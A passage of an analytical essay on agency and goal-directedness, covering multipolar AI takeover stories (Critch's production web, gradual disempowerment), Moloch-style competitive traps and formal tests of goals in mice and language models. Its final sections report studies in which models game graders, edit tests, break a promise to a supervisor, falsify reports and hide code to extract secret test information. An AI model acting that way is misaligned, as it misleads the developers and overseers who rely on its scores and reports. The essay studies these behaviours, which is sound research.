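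The other speaker would add "with respect to you", which matters because a very fast trader may be able to profit from gaps that everyone else is too slow to exploit. A bigger problem is that a boulder can't be money-pumped either, so agents may need resistance to pumping, but it can't be enough to make something an agent.

*Is the Invisible Hand an agent?* leaves its question open, noting that the incentives of a market's members don't add up neatly to incentives for the whole. It argues that the question matters in practice because an agent might try to evade or outsmart you. But a market can frustrate a plan in this way without being an agent. If a city caps rents at £800 a month, landlords who used to charge £1,000 may start charging £200 for the furniture. The city's officials should plan for landlords to look for gaps in the cap because they want the money, even though nobody is coordinating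 them.

### A walk to a restaurant and a web of companies

A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, opens with the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It can be easier to change the outcome of such a process for everyone than for one person. A friend who would rather not eat there may do better to suggest another restaurant to the whole group than to try to pull one companion away.

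The essay's main example is a story about what it calls the production web. Software companies develop an AI program to advise managers, and it turns out that it can do nearly all of the managers' work. Companies that use it make decisions faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities, until together they can keep going without buying anything from outside. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management program. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all of these companies' workers, who leave with generous payments.

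At first customers benefit because goods become very cheap. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies.

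Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. A much faster version begins with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency. The ending is always the same because competitive pressure to produce works as a control loop that removes slow methods of production, whoever uses them. On this view, "many agents each played a part" and "competition gradually excluded people" are both correct explanations, just as chemical and biological explanations of a body can both be correct.

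The variants illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it, because one author wrote them all and chose their endings. One reader complained that companies in the stories always make the most efficient change available. Real companies, especially large ones, can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to the changes. The loop is also more like natural selection, which favours whatever does better than its neighbours, than like a thermostat, because competitive pressure continues at every level of production.

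To count as an agent under the essay's informal condition, such a process must have a boundary that cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and it must tend to keep working if someone interferes with one of them. Competition between companies seems to meet both parts, since it involves a manager's decisions at work but not the manager's piano lessons, and it continues if the manager resigns. Yet Critch advises against calling these processes agents, at least for these stories, because doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth.

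That is good advice, because the condition also seems to fit a traffic jam. A jam involves its drivers' braking but not their conversations, and it lasts for hours while cars join at the back and leave at the front. Nobody thinks a jam has a goal. The condition describes how a process can outlast its members, and a process can meet it without having a goal.

### Why the owners would starve

Several readers objected that the story works only if the companies' AI systems are misaligned with their owners. Shareholders need food and air. If these ran short, an AI system that did what its shareholders wanted would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. An automated chief executive would at least warn the board in advance. Competition explains why companies invest heavily, but it doesn't explain why their owners never get to use the proceeds.

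One might answer that owners who spend anything on themselves will lose to those who reinvest everything. This effect is real but slow. Suppose that each family's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income it saves, and that one family saves 95% while everyone else saves 99%. When total wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the family's share of it has changed by a factor of about

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

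The family has lost roughly a third of its relative position, but it is nearly 7,000 times richer than when it started.

The reply to the objection was that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition gradually reduces it, even though every automated chief executive obeys its board. At first the system checks its plans with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, perhaps because competition law discourages one.

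The critics still objected that a system is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further and further from what they want. One of them added that a few governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown, and that they have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, these governments would hear about the danger in time to act.

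The objection seems right about the end of the story, where people who own the factories die for lack of things the factories could have supplied. Something must have gone wrong between the owners and their machines, and "competition" doesn't explain what. The objection is less reassuring for people who own no shares. When the mine's owners flooded a village, their pumps did exactly what the owners wanted, and the villagers still lost their homes.

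### Moloch and a thousand fish farms

Competitive traps don't need AI. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if nobody does anything about it, they all earn nothing. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If k farms run no filter, the monthly profits are

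with a filter: 700 − k

without a filter: 1,000 − k

When every farm has a filter, each earns $700. A farmer who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, for a gain of $299, however many others have already switched theirs off. If all the farmers follow this reasoning, they earn nothing again, although they all preferred the $700.

Alexander's other examples include arms races, cancer and countries that cut taxes to attract businesses from one another. He asks, "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" His figurative answer is Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, whom he borrows from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He thinks picturing an agent behind the system makes it clearer that there isn't one.

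The name does help people notice the incentives behind a problem. Someone who looks for a villain among the fish farmers will find a thousand ordinary people, and may conclude that nothing is wrong. Blaming Moloch at least directs attention to the incentives they share. *But actually, egregores* describes beginning to take such processes more seriously, including the ones behind a social media habit, after picturing them as a "Big Bad". (An egregore is a spirit that a group supposedly creates by its shared thoughts.)

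But the name gives a poor idea of how to fix the lake. If someone invents a filter that costs nothing to run, every farmer will leave it on, because none of them ever wanted dirty water. A demon that wanted dirty water would look for another way to pollute. The farmers are the ones to watch, since a fine of $300 a month is enough to make the existing filter worth running but also gives them a reason to run it only on inspection days. The name also groups together problems that need different solutions, since a fine can change what farmers do but has no effect on a tumour.

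*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay's pessimism depends on assuming that people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness might win if they were only 95% selfish. We can check this roughly with the fish farms. Switching off a filter gains the farmer $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each. If the farmer values a neighbour's dollar at 5 cents, those losses count for only about $50, so the farmer still switches the filter off. To leave it on, the farmer would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. So a little kindness isn't enough here by itself, though it may be enough to get the farmers to vote for the fine.

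These are examples of the two kinds of remedy that Critch recommends using together. One changes what the agents care about, and the other changes the rules they compete under.

### An economy that no longer needs people

The fish farmers at least produce something people want to eat, because people are the ones with money to buy fish. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what would happen if this stopped being true. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, from a computer program to an economy, satisfies what humans want. This definition concerns a system's effects, so they can call an economy misaligned without first showing that it has a goal.

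On their account, people keep large social systems working in their interest in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote or boycott a company, and less noticeably because these systems depend on human work and thought. Someone who buys a cup of coffee benefits from the work of farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who mostly worked for their own sakes. The buyer can pay for it because somebody pays the buyer to work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

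If AI systems did most of the work, most of this money would by default go elsewhere. The economy is retargetable in a way a river isn't, because the builders who put up houses for families will put up data centres for whoever pays more. States might change in a similar way. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Even harmful ideologies have so far needed living people to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do.

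Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system can put more strain on another. If a government taxes the profits of AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it solves their immediate problem. But they now depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Society as a whole could move away from what people want even if no one planned it and each AI system followed its instructions correctly.

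This account improves on the production web in that it doesn't need the owners' machines to turn against them. Most people live mainly on wages, so they could lose their influence even if every company served its shareholders faithfully. It is less clear why they would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They treat technology as if it developed by its own logic while society slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods can organise, and Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

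Jedlička's point shows an important difference between these processes and a flood. A forecast doesn't change how much rain falls, but if enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they will withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, and people presumably publish warnings about AI in the hope that this will happen.

*Gradual Disempowerment* does consider opposition, and proposes taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight. It expects these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more they cost, the stronger the temptation to evade them. Countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI might also fall behind those that didn't. These are good reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but they don't show that it will fail. Its chances depend more on how strongly countries compete than on whether anyone calls the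 economy an agent.

### Research, Bob's business and a company without staff

The online exchange about the flooding river began when one participant compared scientific research to a rogue superintelligence. Research does at least look like an agent-agnostic process. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay on natural selection in 1858, Darwin had been working on the same idea for about twenty years. If either of them had given up, the world would still have had the theory. Persuading one scientist to stop is therefore a hard way to prevent a dangerous discovery. Negotiating with research as a whole is also hard, because although a university can sign an agreement, nobody has the authority to promise on behalf of all researchers that a certain experiment will never take place. Research therefore lacks the capacity for commitment that Pettit requires of a group agent.

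However, the comparison with a superintelligence goes too far. Research is less opaque because scientists publish their methods, though nobody can know in advance what they will find. Scientists can also change course together. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause largely held until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. The field's small size probably helped. Such a request would have had no effect on a river, and a superintelligence with its own goal might have pretended to agree to it.

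When a process made of people turns out badly, it may be impossible to say whose values the result reflects. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a man, Bob, who can buy an AI system to plan his business strategy and make his business thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as business owners who believe in climate change still run petrol vans. The systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

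People often sort AI disasters into misuse, which the people involved wanted; misalignment, which only the AI wanted; and accidents, which nobody in power wanted. Bob's case fits all three. He got a good business and the AI systems got the future, at everyone else's expense. Bob knowingly accepted this outcome, the AI systems had strange values, and the legislators who left the decision to people like him may never have meant to do so. Grace concludes that it may not make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values.

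Bob and his AI system did have goals, and the AI system's goal was misaligned with those of most of humanity. But knowing everyone's goals would not have been enough to predict the result without also knowing who was allowed to make the decision and who had to live with it.

A company run entirely by AI agents raises a further difficulty, because specialists might see different agents in it. An economist could see a single firm that seems well aligned because it obeys the law and earns money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might check each program and find that it pursues the objectives its designers gave it. Someone who studies cooperation could see a competitor in a race that is making everyone less safe. A biologist might compare the company to a field planted with a single crop, which grows very well but is vulnerable to a single disease.

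Most of the disagreement about whether the company is aligned disappears once each specialist says whose values they mean. The company can be good for its shareholders this year, bad for the public, and bad for the shareholders in ten years, just as one flood can ruin a shopkeeper and help a farmer. These verdicts can all be true, and none of them depends on whether the company is one agent or many, although some people infer its alignment from the kind of agent they take it to be.

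The number of agents does matter to a regulator who wants the company to leave the race. If a board or program can commit the whole company to a deal and make it comply, the regulator can negotiate with that board or program. If the company is a market in which thousands of programs bid against one another, no one can make that deal, and the regulator will have to change what the programs are rewarded for.

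## A mouse in a maze, a language model, and tests that measure goals

A regulator deciding whether to bargain with a company's programs or change their incentives would like a test that identifies which programs are agents. Computer scientists have proposed several such tests since 2018, and an example with one mouse and one piece of cheese can explain three of them.

The mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor. Before each trial, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the cheese goes at the left or right end. The mouse can smell where the cheese is, and runs one way or the other.

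### Two ways to describe a mouse

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two kinds of description that compete to explain the same behaviour. A *device* description lists how the system responds to each input. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever serves it best. If an observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

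P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the agent descriptions, and D is its probability averaged over the device descriptions.

In the corridor, a device description needs two numbers: how often the mouse goes left when the smell comes from the left, and how often it goes left when the smell comes from the right. An agent description with cheese as the goal needs only one: how often the mouse goes towards the cheese. Suppose the observer initially treats all values of each number as equally likely. The probability that the same thing happens n times out of n is then 1/(n + 1). If the mouse reaches the cheese in all ten trials, five on each side, A is 1/11 and D is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 36/47, or about 77%. If the mouse instead turns left every time, D is still 1/36 but A is 1/2,772,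 and the probability drops to about 1%.

Moving the cheese matters because, if it had stayed at the right-hand end throughout, "it goes right" and "it goes to the cheese" would have predicted the same thing. A mouse that always went right would have made A and D both equal to 1/11, and the answer would have stayed at 50% however long the experiment lasted.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their descriptions, a device reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, while an agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method strongly favoured the device description. It also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls, although an onlooker might well say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. When the triangle went straight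 to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The method also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device was unlikely to reach it at all. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. This counted as the behaviour of an agent only if the agent descriptions allowed the goal to change.

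The method turns Yudkowsky's condition, that talk of a goal should shorten the description, into a calculation. Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is on the borderline, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Describing the Go program AlphaGo's move-choosing network as a device means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

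The answer depends on which descriptions the observer allows. If any computer program counts as a device, a program containing a planner and a goal is also a device, so an agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for computing time as well as length, which increases the penalty for including a planner. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, because it reflects the observer's prior knowledge.

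### Ice on the floor

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method which looks only at what a system does could wrongly classify the rock as an agent with the goal of stopping the water. In their view, an agent is a system that would change its policy (the rule that connects what it observes with what it does) if its actions affected the world in a different way. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

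Their own example puts the mouse on ice and gives it no smell to follow. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

choosing right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.7

choosing left: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.3

so a mouse that wants the cheese should choose right. Now suppose that the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that p is 0.25. Choosing right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and choosing left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will start setting off to the left in order to end up on the right.

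To apply the test, an experimenter lets the mouse repeat the trial until its behaviour settles, then changes p or q for all later trials and waits for the behaviour to settle again. If the mouse's rule has changed, its movement was a decision. The experimenter can work out what the decision was for by changing other features in the same way. A change that lasts only one trial shows nothing, because the mouse has no chance to learn about it.

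A toy mouse with a cheese sensor wired to its wheels could match the real mouse in the first corridor, and the Bayesian comparison would give it the same 77%. But if someone swapped the wires to its wheels, it would keep running away from the cheese. The thermostat that an electrician connected the wrong way round had the same fault. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself but is one together with its designers, since they would have built it differently for a heater that cooled the room. They say something similar about reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a higher score. By their definition, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because nothing changes the policy after training.

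The test is harder to apply to a spinal reflex. A hand pulls back from a hot stove before any signal reaches the brain, and it would keep doing so for some time even if pulling back made the burn worse, so it is unclear whether the reflex is a policy at all. One could argue that people would have evolved a different reflex if pulling back made burns worse, and that the reflex therefore inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. But this treats natural selection as the agent. Selection passes the test because it changes organisms when their traits begin to have different effects, yet it has no goal. A test that includes the process that made a system therefore has to count some things without goals as agents.

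Someone also has to decide which facts belong to the policy and which to the world. Kenton and colleagues get a natural division from repeated trials, since a policy stays fixed within a trial but can change between trials. This works well for the mouse but less well for a language model, a program that produces text and can use it to give commands to other software. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. Even if the weights then stay fixed, the model can behave differently after reading a message saying that a command now has a new effect. The model counts as having adapted if its policy is the way it behaves after reading the message, but not if its policy is its weights.

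### Half a bit of wanting cheese

Real mice make mistakes, so it would be useful to measure how strongly their behaviour indicates a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random.

One begins by choosing a goal, such as a value of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. One then constructs a range of predictions, each of which assumes a certain level of success at the goal and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between two ends of a corridor, they have the form

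P(towards the cheese) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

where β is zero for a mouse that chooses at random and rises as the mouse gets better at finding cheese. One picks the β that best fits what the mouse did, and compares that prediction with a coin toss:

score = average of log₂(probability given to each choice) − log₂(1/2)

If the mouse goes to the cheese in a share r of the trials, the best β makes the predicted probability equal to r, and the score becomes

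score = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

A mouse that chooses the cheese 90% of the time has a β of about 1.1 and scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits. The score is 0 at 50%, 0.28 at 80%, and 1 at 100%, so getting one trial in ten wrong lowers the score from its maximum by nearly half.

A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the cheese predicts its choices just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a minus sign to any behaviour that does worse than chance. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because β halves. The highest possible score rises with the number of choices, so a mouse that makes ten two-way turns can score up to 10 bits. This makes sense if the score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, but a mouse in a long maze doesn't necessarily want its cheese ten times as much.

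The toy with the cheese sensor gets full marks here too, as does any other device that reliably steers towards the cheese. For perfect performance in the first corridor, the three tests give these results:

| | Probability of being an agent after ten trials | Changes its policy when its choices have new effects | Score for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the cheese and can relearn | 77% | yes | 1 bit |
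| Toy with a cheese sensor | 77% | no | 1 bit |
| Toy that always turns left | 1% | no | 0 bits |

The Bayesian comparison and the score both summarise behaviour only in the conditions where it was observed. MacDermott and colleagues accept this weakness, and that a goal that predicts behaviour well in some conditions may not do so in others. They suggest that measuring the score again after changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from spurious ones.

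### A craving stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use variations on the same mouse example to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one, they replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so the best it can do is what it would do anyway, and one can't tell optimal behaviour from random behaviour. The same problem arises for a live mouse when there is no cheese to find, because wandering about is then as good a strategy as any.

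Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the score proposed by MacDermott and colleagues may already deal with the stone, because it is always zero for an outcome that a system can't affect. They object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every possible behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. But it is reasonable for a measure of evidence to be zero when there is no evidence. The objection does show that the score can't distinguish a system that wants nothing from one that wants something out of its reach. A mouse in an empty maze may still be looking for cheese, just as the cat at the empty mousehole is waiting for a mouse.

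In another variation, a black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it runs. The score for ending up in the hole should again be zero, because nothing the mouse does can change that outcome. However, the score may change if someone describes the outcome in more detail, for example by recording which side the mouse fell in from. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a modeller has to choose the description. MacDermott and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which almost any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score if its own actions are taken as the goal. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little.

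In the hardest case, two mice are in the same maze, and each can smell the cheese and see the other. If only the first to arrive can eat, the best move for one depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing, or it could have a poor sense of smell. Telling which requires modeling what each mouse thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals in AI systems that deal with people and with one another. It does less to show that there is nothing to measure, since a bluffing mouse and a mouse with a poor sense of smell would behave differently once the other mouse had gone.

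Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to tell apart two similar goals, as others did about the waiting cat and the thermostat. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that particular piece or any piece, and it might want to eat the cheese now or only to keep it from another mouse.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this can make a measurement misleading. They computed the best way for a simulated agent to cross a windy grid, avoiding a cliff, and reach a goal area of one to four squares. With one goal square, the agent scored 37.8 for the reward they had set, in units of about 1.44 bits. With four, it scored 18.9, because more ways of behaving would do well, so success was weaker evidence of an aim. When they searched many possible goals for one that better fitted the same behaviour, the score with four squares was 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it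 seemed to be aiming only for those. Someone who didn't know the reward would have inferred a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising.

The obvious remedy is to block the nearest squares and see whether the agent heads for the others. This can rule out rival goals one at a time but never all of them, which is normal in experimental science. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

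### How hard a language model tries

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese may not want it or may not be able to find it. The same uncertainty affects tests of language models, because most of them measure success. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate willingness from ability by asking how much of its ability a model uses towards a goal in its instructions. Their measure is

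goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the result the model would have achieved if it had used all its abilities.

In one task, a model had three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. One reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by only 0.2. The researchers tested how well each model could measure in a separate task, where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors from that task to the true heights and choosing the two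 blocks that looked tallest.

With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres, and the tallest possible is 17.5. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.3 but averages only 16.8. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.78. A model that measures less accurately and can average only 16.5 scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are lower.

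Everitt and colleagues also asked the models to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, they had to build the towers step by step, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared in a fifth of the updates. A final task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks.

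Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short when measuring blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, though no block was taller than that. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide which towers to build.

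The measure gave different results from success alone. On the step-by-step task, no model was perfect, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all the ability they had. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower of 15 blocks and measured how far each model rebuilt it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement fell far short of closing the gap between its performance and its ability.

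Everitt and colleagues checked that the longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the models' carelessness. Their interpretation still assumes that a model tries hard at the small tasks, since otherwise its results on them would underestimate what it can do. The formula is also undefined for the cheese-craving stone, because the stone's actual, random and best results are all equal, which gives zero divided by zero.

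The goals in these experiments came from the instructions, much as the thermostat's came from the dial. The results support the claim that a language model can pursue such a goal to a measurable degree across several kinds of task, but they don't show that it has any goal of its own. A model might stop measuring early because it is only weakly pursuing the goal of building the tower, or because it learned during training to finish quickly and write short answers. Everitt and colleagues mention the second possibility and compare it with the way animals save energy. The models date from early 2025 or before, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so we can infer little about present systems from the ranking.

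### Looking for the goal inside

With a thermostat, you can take off the cover and see where the contact is. An equally direct method for AI systems would be to read a goal from the numbers inside a network. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to do this with a *probe*, a second, usually simpler program that learns to recognise a feature of a network from its internal state. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the probe learned to distinguish systems trained with sparse feedback from systems trained with frequent feedback, and Xu and Rivera took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. The probe can therefore detect goal-directedness only as reliably as sparse feedback indicates it.

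Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such probes can work. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither a simple probe nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that many arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, so there is no single pattern to find. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse is aware only of looking for something yellow but is really looking for cheese.

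The experiment is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that goals can't be found inside a network. A network's weights determine everything it does, so any difference in the networks' behavior must have come from a difference in their weights, even if these probes didn't detect it. Sorting points into two groups is also a very weak example of having a goal.

Højmark and colleagues review more positive evidence from large models, drawn from Anthropic's reports. It concerns *graders*, the automated processes that score a model's work during training. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of its attempts at training tasks, although neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned one. Probes of Claude Fable 5 found different internal patterns for tasks that were easier to cheat on and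 tasks that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the pattern for the grader, the model behaved differently and earned lower scores.

This last result matters most because an internal pattern that represents the grader is not by itself a goal. A driver can know that there is a speed camera ahead without wanting to please it. But if suppressing the pattern lowers the model's score, the model was using it to earn that score. This is close to Okasha's suggestion that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal and guides what the system does, though nobody has shown that the model compares the grader's approval with its present situation in the way Okasha describes.

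### Pleasing the grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what earns a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling them apart requires making the two goals conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing what models believed about their graders. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that such beliefs guide its behaviour.

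Telling a model what the grader likes can fail, because the model may suspect a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and users preferred different styles and, apparently for that reason, chose the users' style. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and company style guides. These described what various parties preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences.

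One set of documents concerned quotation marks. A programmer writing in the language Python can put either single or double marks round a piece of text, and the program will run the same way. If a model learned only that the grader liked single marks, it might guess that users liked them too and switch to please the users. The documents therefore gave the grader and the users opposite tastes, and a second copy of the model read documents with the tastes reversed. The effect of the grader is then

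gap = (rate of single marks when the grader likes single and users like double) − (rate when the grader likes double and users like single)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers reported most of their results in log-odds, which keep the measure from flattening out near 0% and 100%. They made similar comparisons for two other choices of programming style. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law, which they expected to matter least.

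Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to the copy rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, and this copy did favour users more than the original had, but the result leaves some doubt about how to interpret a small difference between parties.

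The main experiment used four unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whichever party the grader was set against. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, the gaps stayed flat or changed much less, so training had not just made the model more responsive to anyone's wishes.

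A harder choice concerned honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model could then finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared an early version with a late one:

| What the documents described | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
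| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version's behavior fits a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards. If it had only wanted to finish its work, it should have kept breaking the promise when the grader rewarded honesty, and if it had wanted to obey OpenAI's leadership, the two figures should have been reversed. The same contrast appeared in a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify a report. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the larger change came from learning that the grader valued honesty.

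This resembles making the ice slippery under the mouse, except that the researchers changed what the model believed its actions would earn, not the world itself. It supports the claim that the late version had a goal in the sense that Kenton and colleagues require, because its policy changed to match the grader's supposed tastes. It is also stronger evidence than cheating alone, because a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" may only have a habit, like the toy that runs towards cheese until someone swaps its wires. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, had trained two models on tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents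 never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b in particular seems to have learned something more general than a habit of editing them.

The difference matters to developers because penalising one way of cheating should remove a habit, but a model that seeks the grader's approval may look for another way to cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its trial submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model cheated under ordinary test conditions, with no invented documents, but this alone can't show whether it had a general aim or many separate tricks.

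The measurements of o3 come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked, and some models that could recite the documents when asked didn't always recall them during the tasks. A small gap might therefore mean that the model doesn't aim to satisfy the grader, or only that it didn't recall what the grader favors.

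Even a large gap doesn't show why a model seeks approval. A high score might be its final goal, or a way to avoid further training that would change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both cases as reward-seeking, because in both the model does what it thinks the grader rewards while the grader is watching. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to convince a model that no grader could affect it any longer, and then see what it did.

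## Whether agency is a useful description or a real feature

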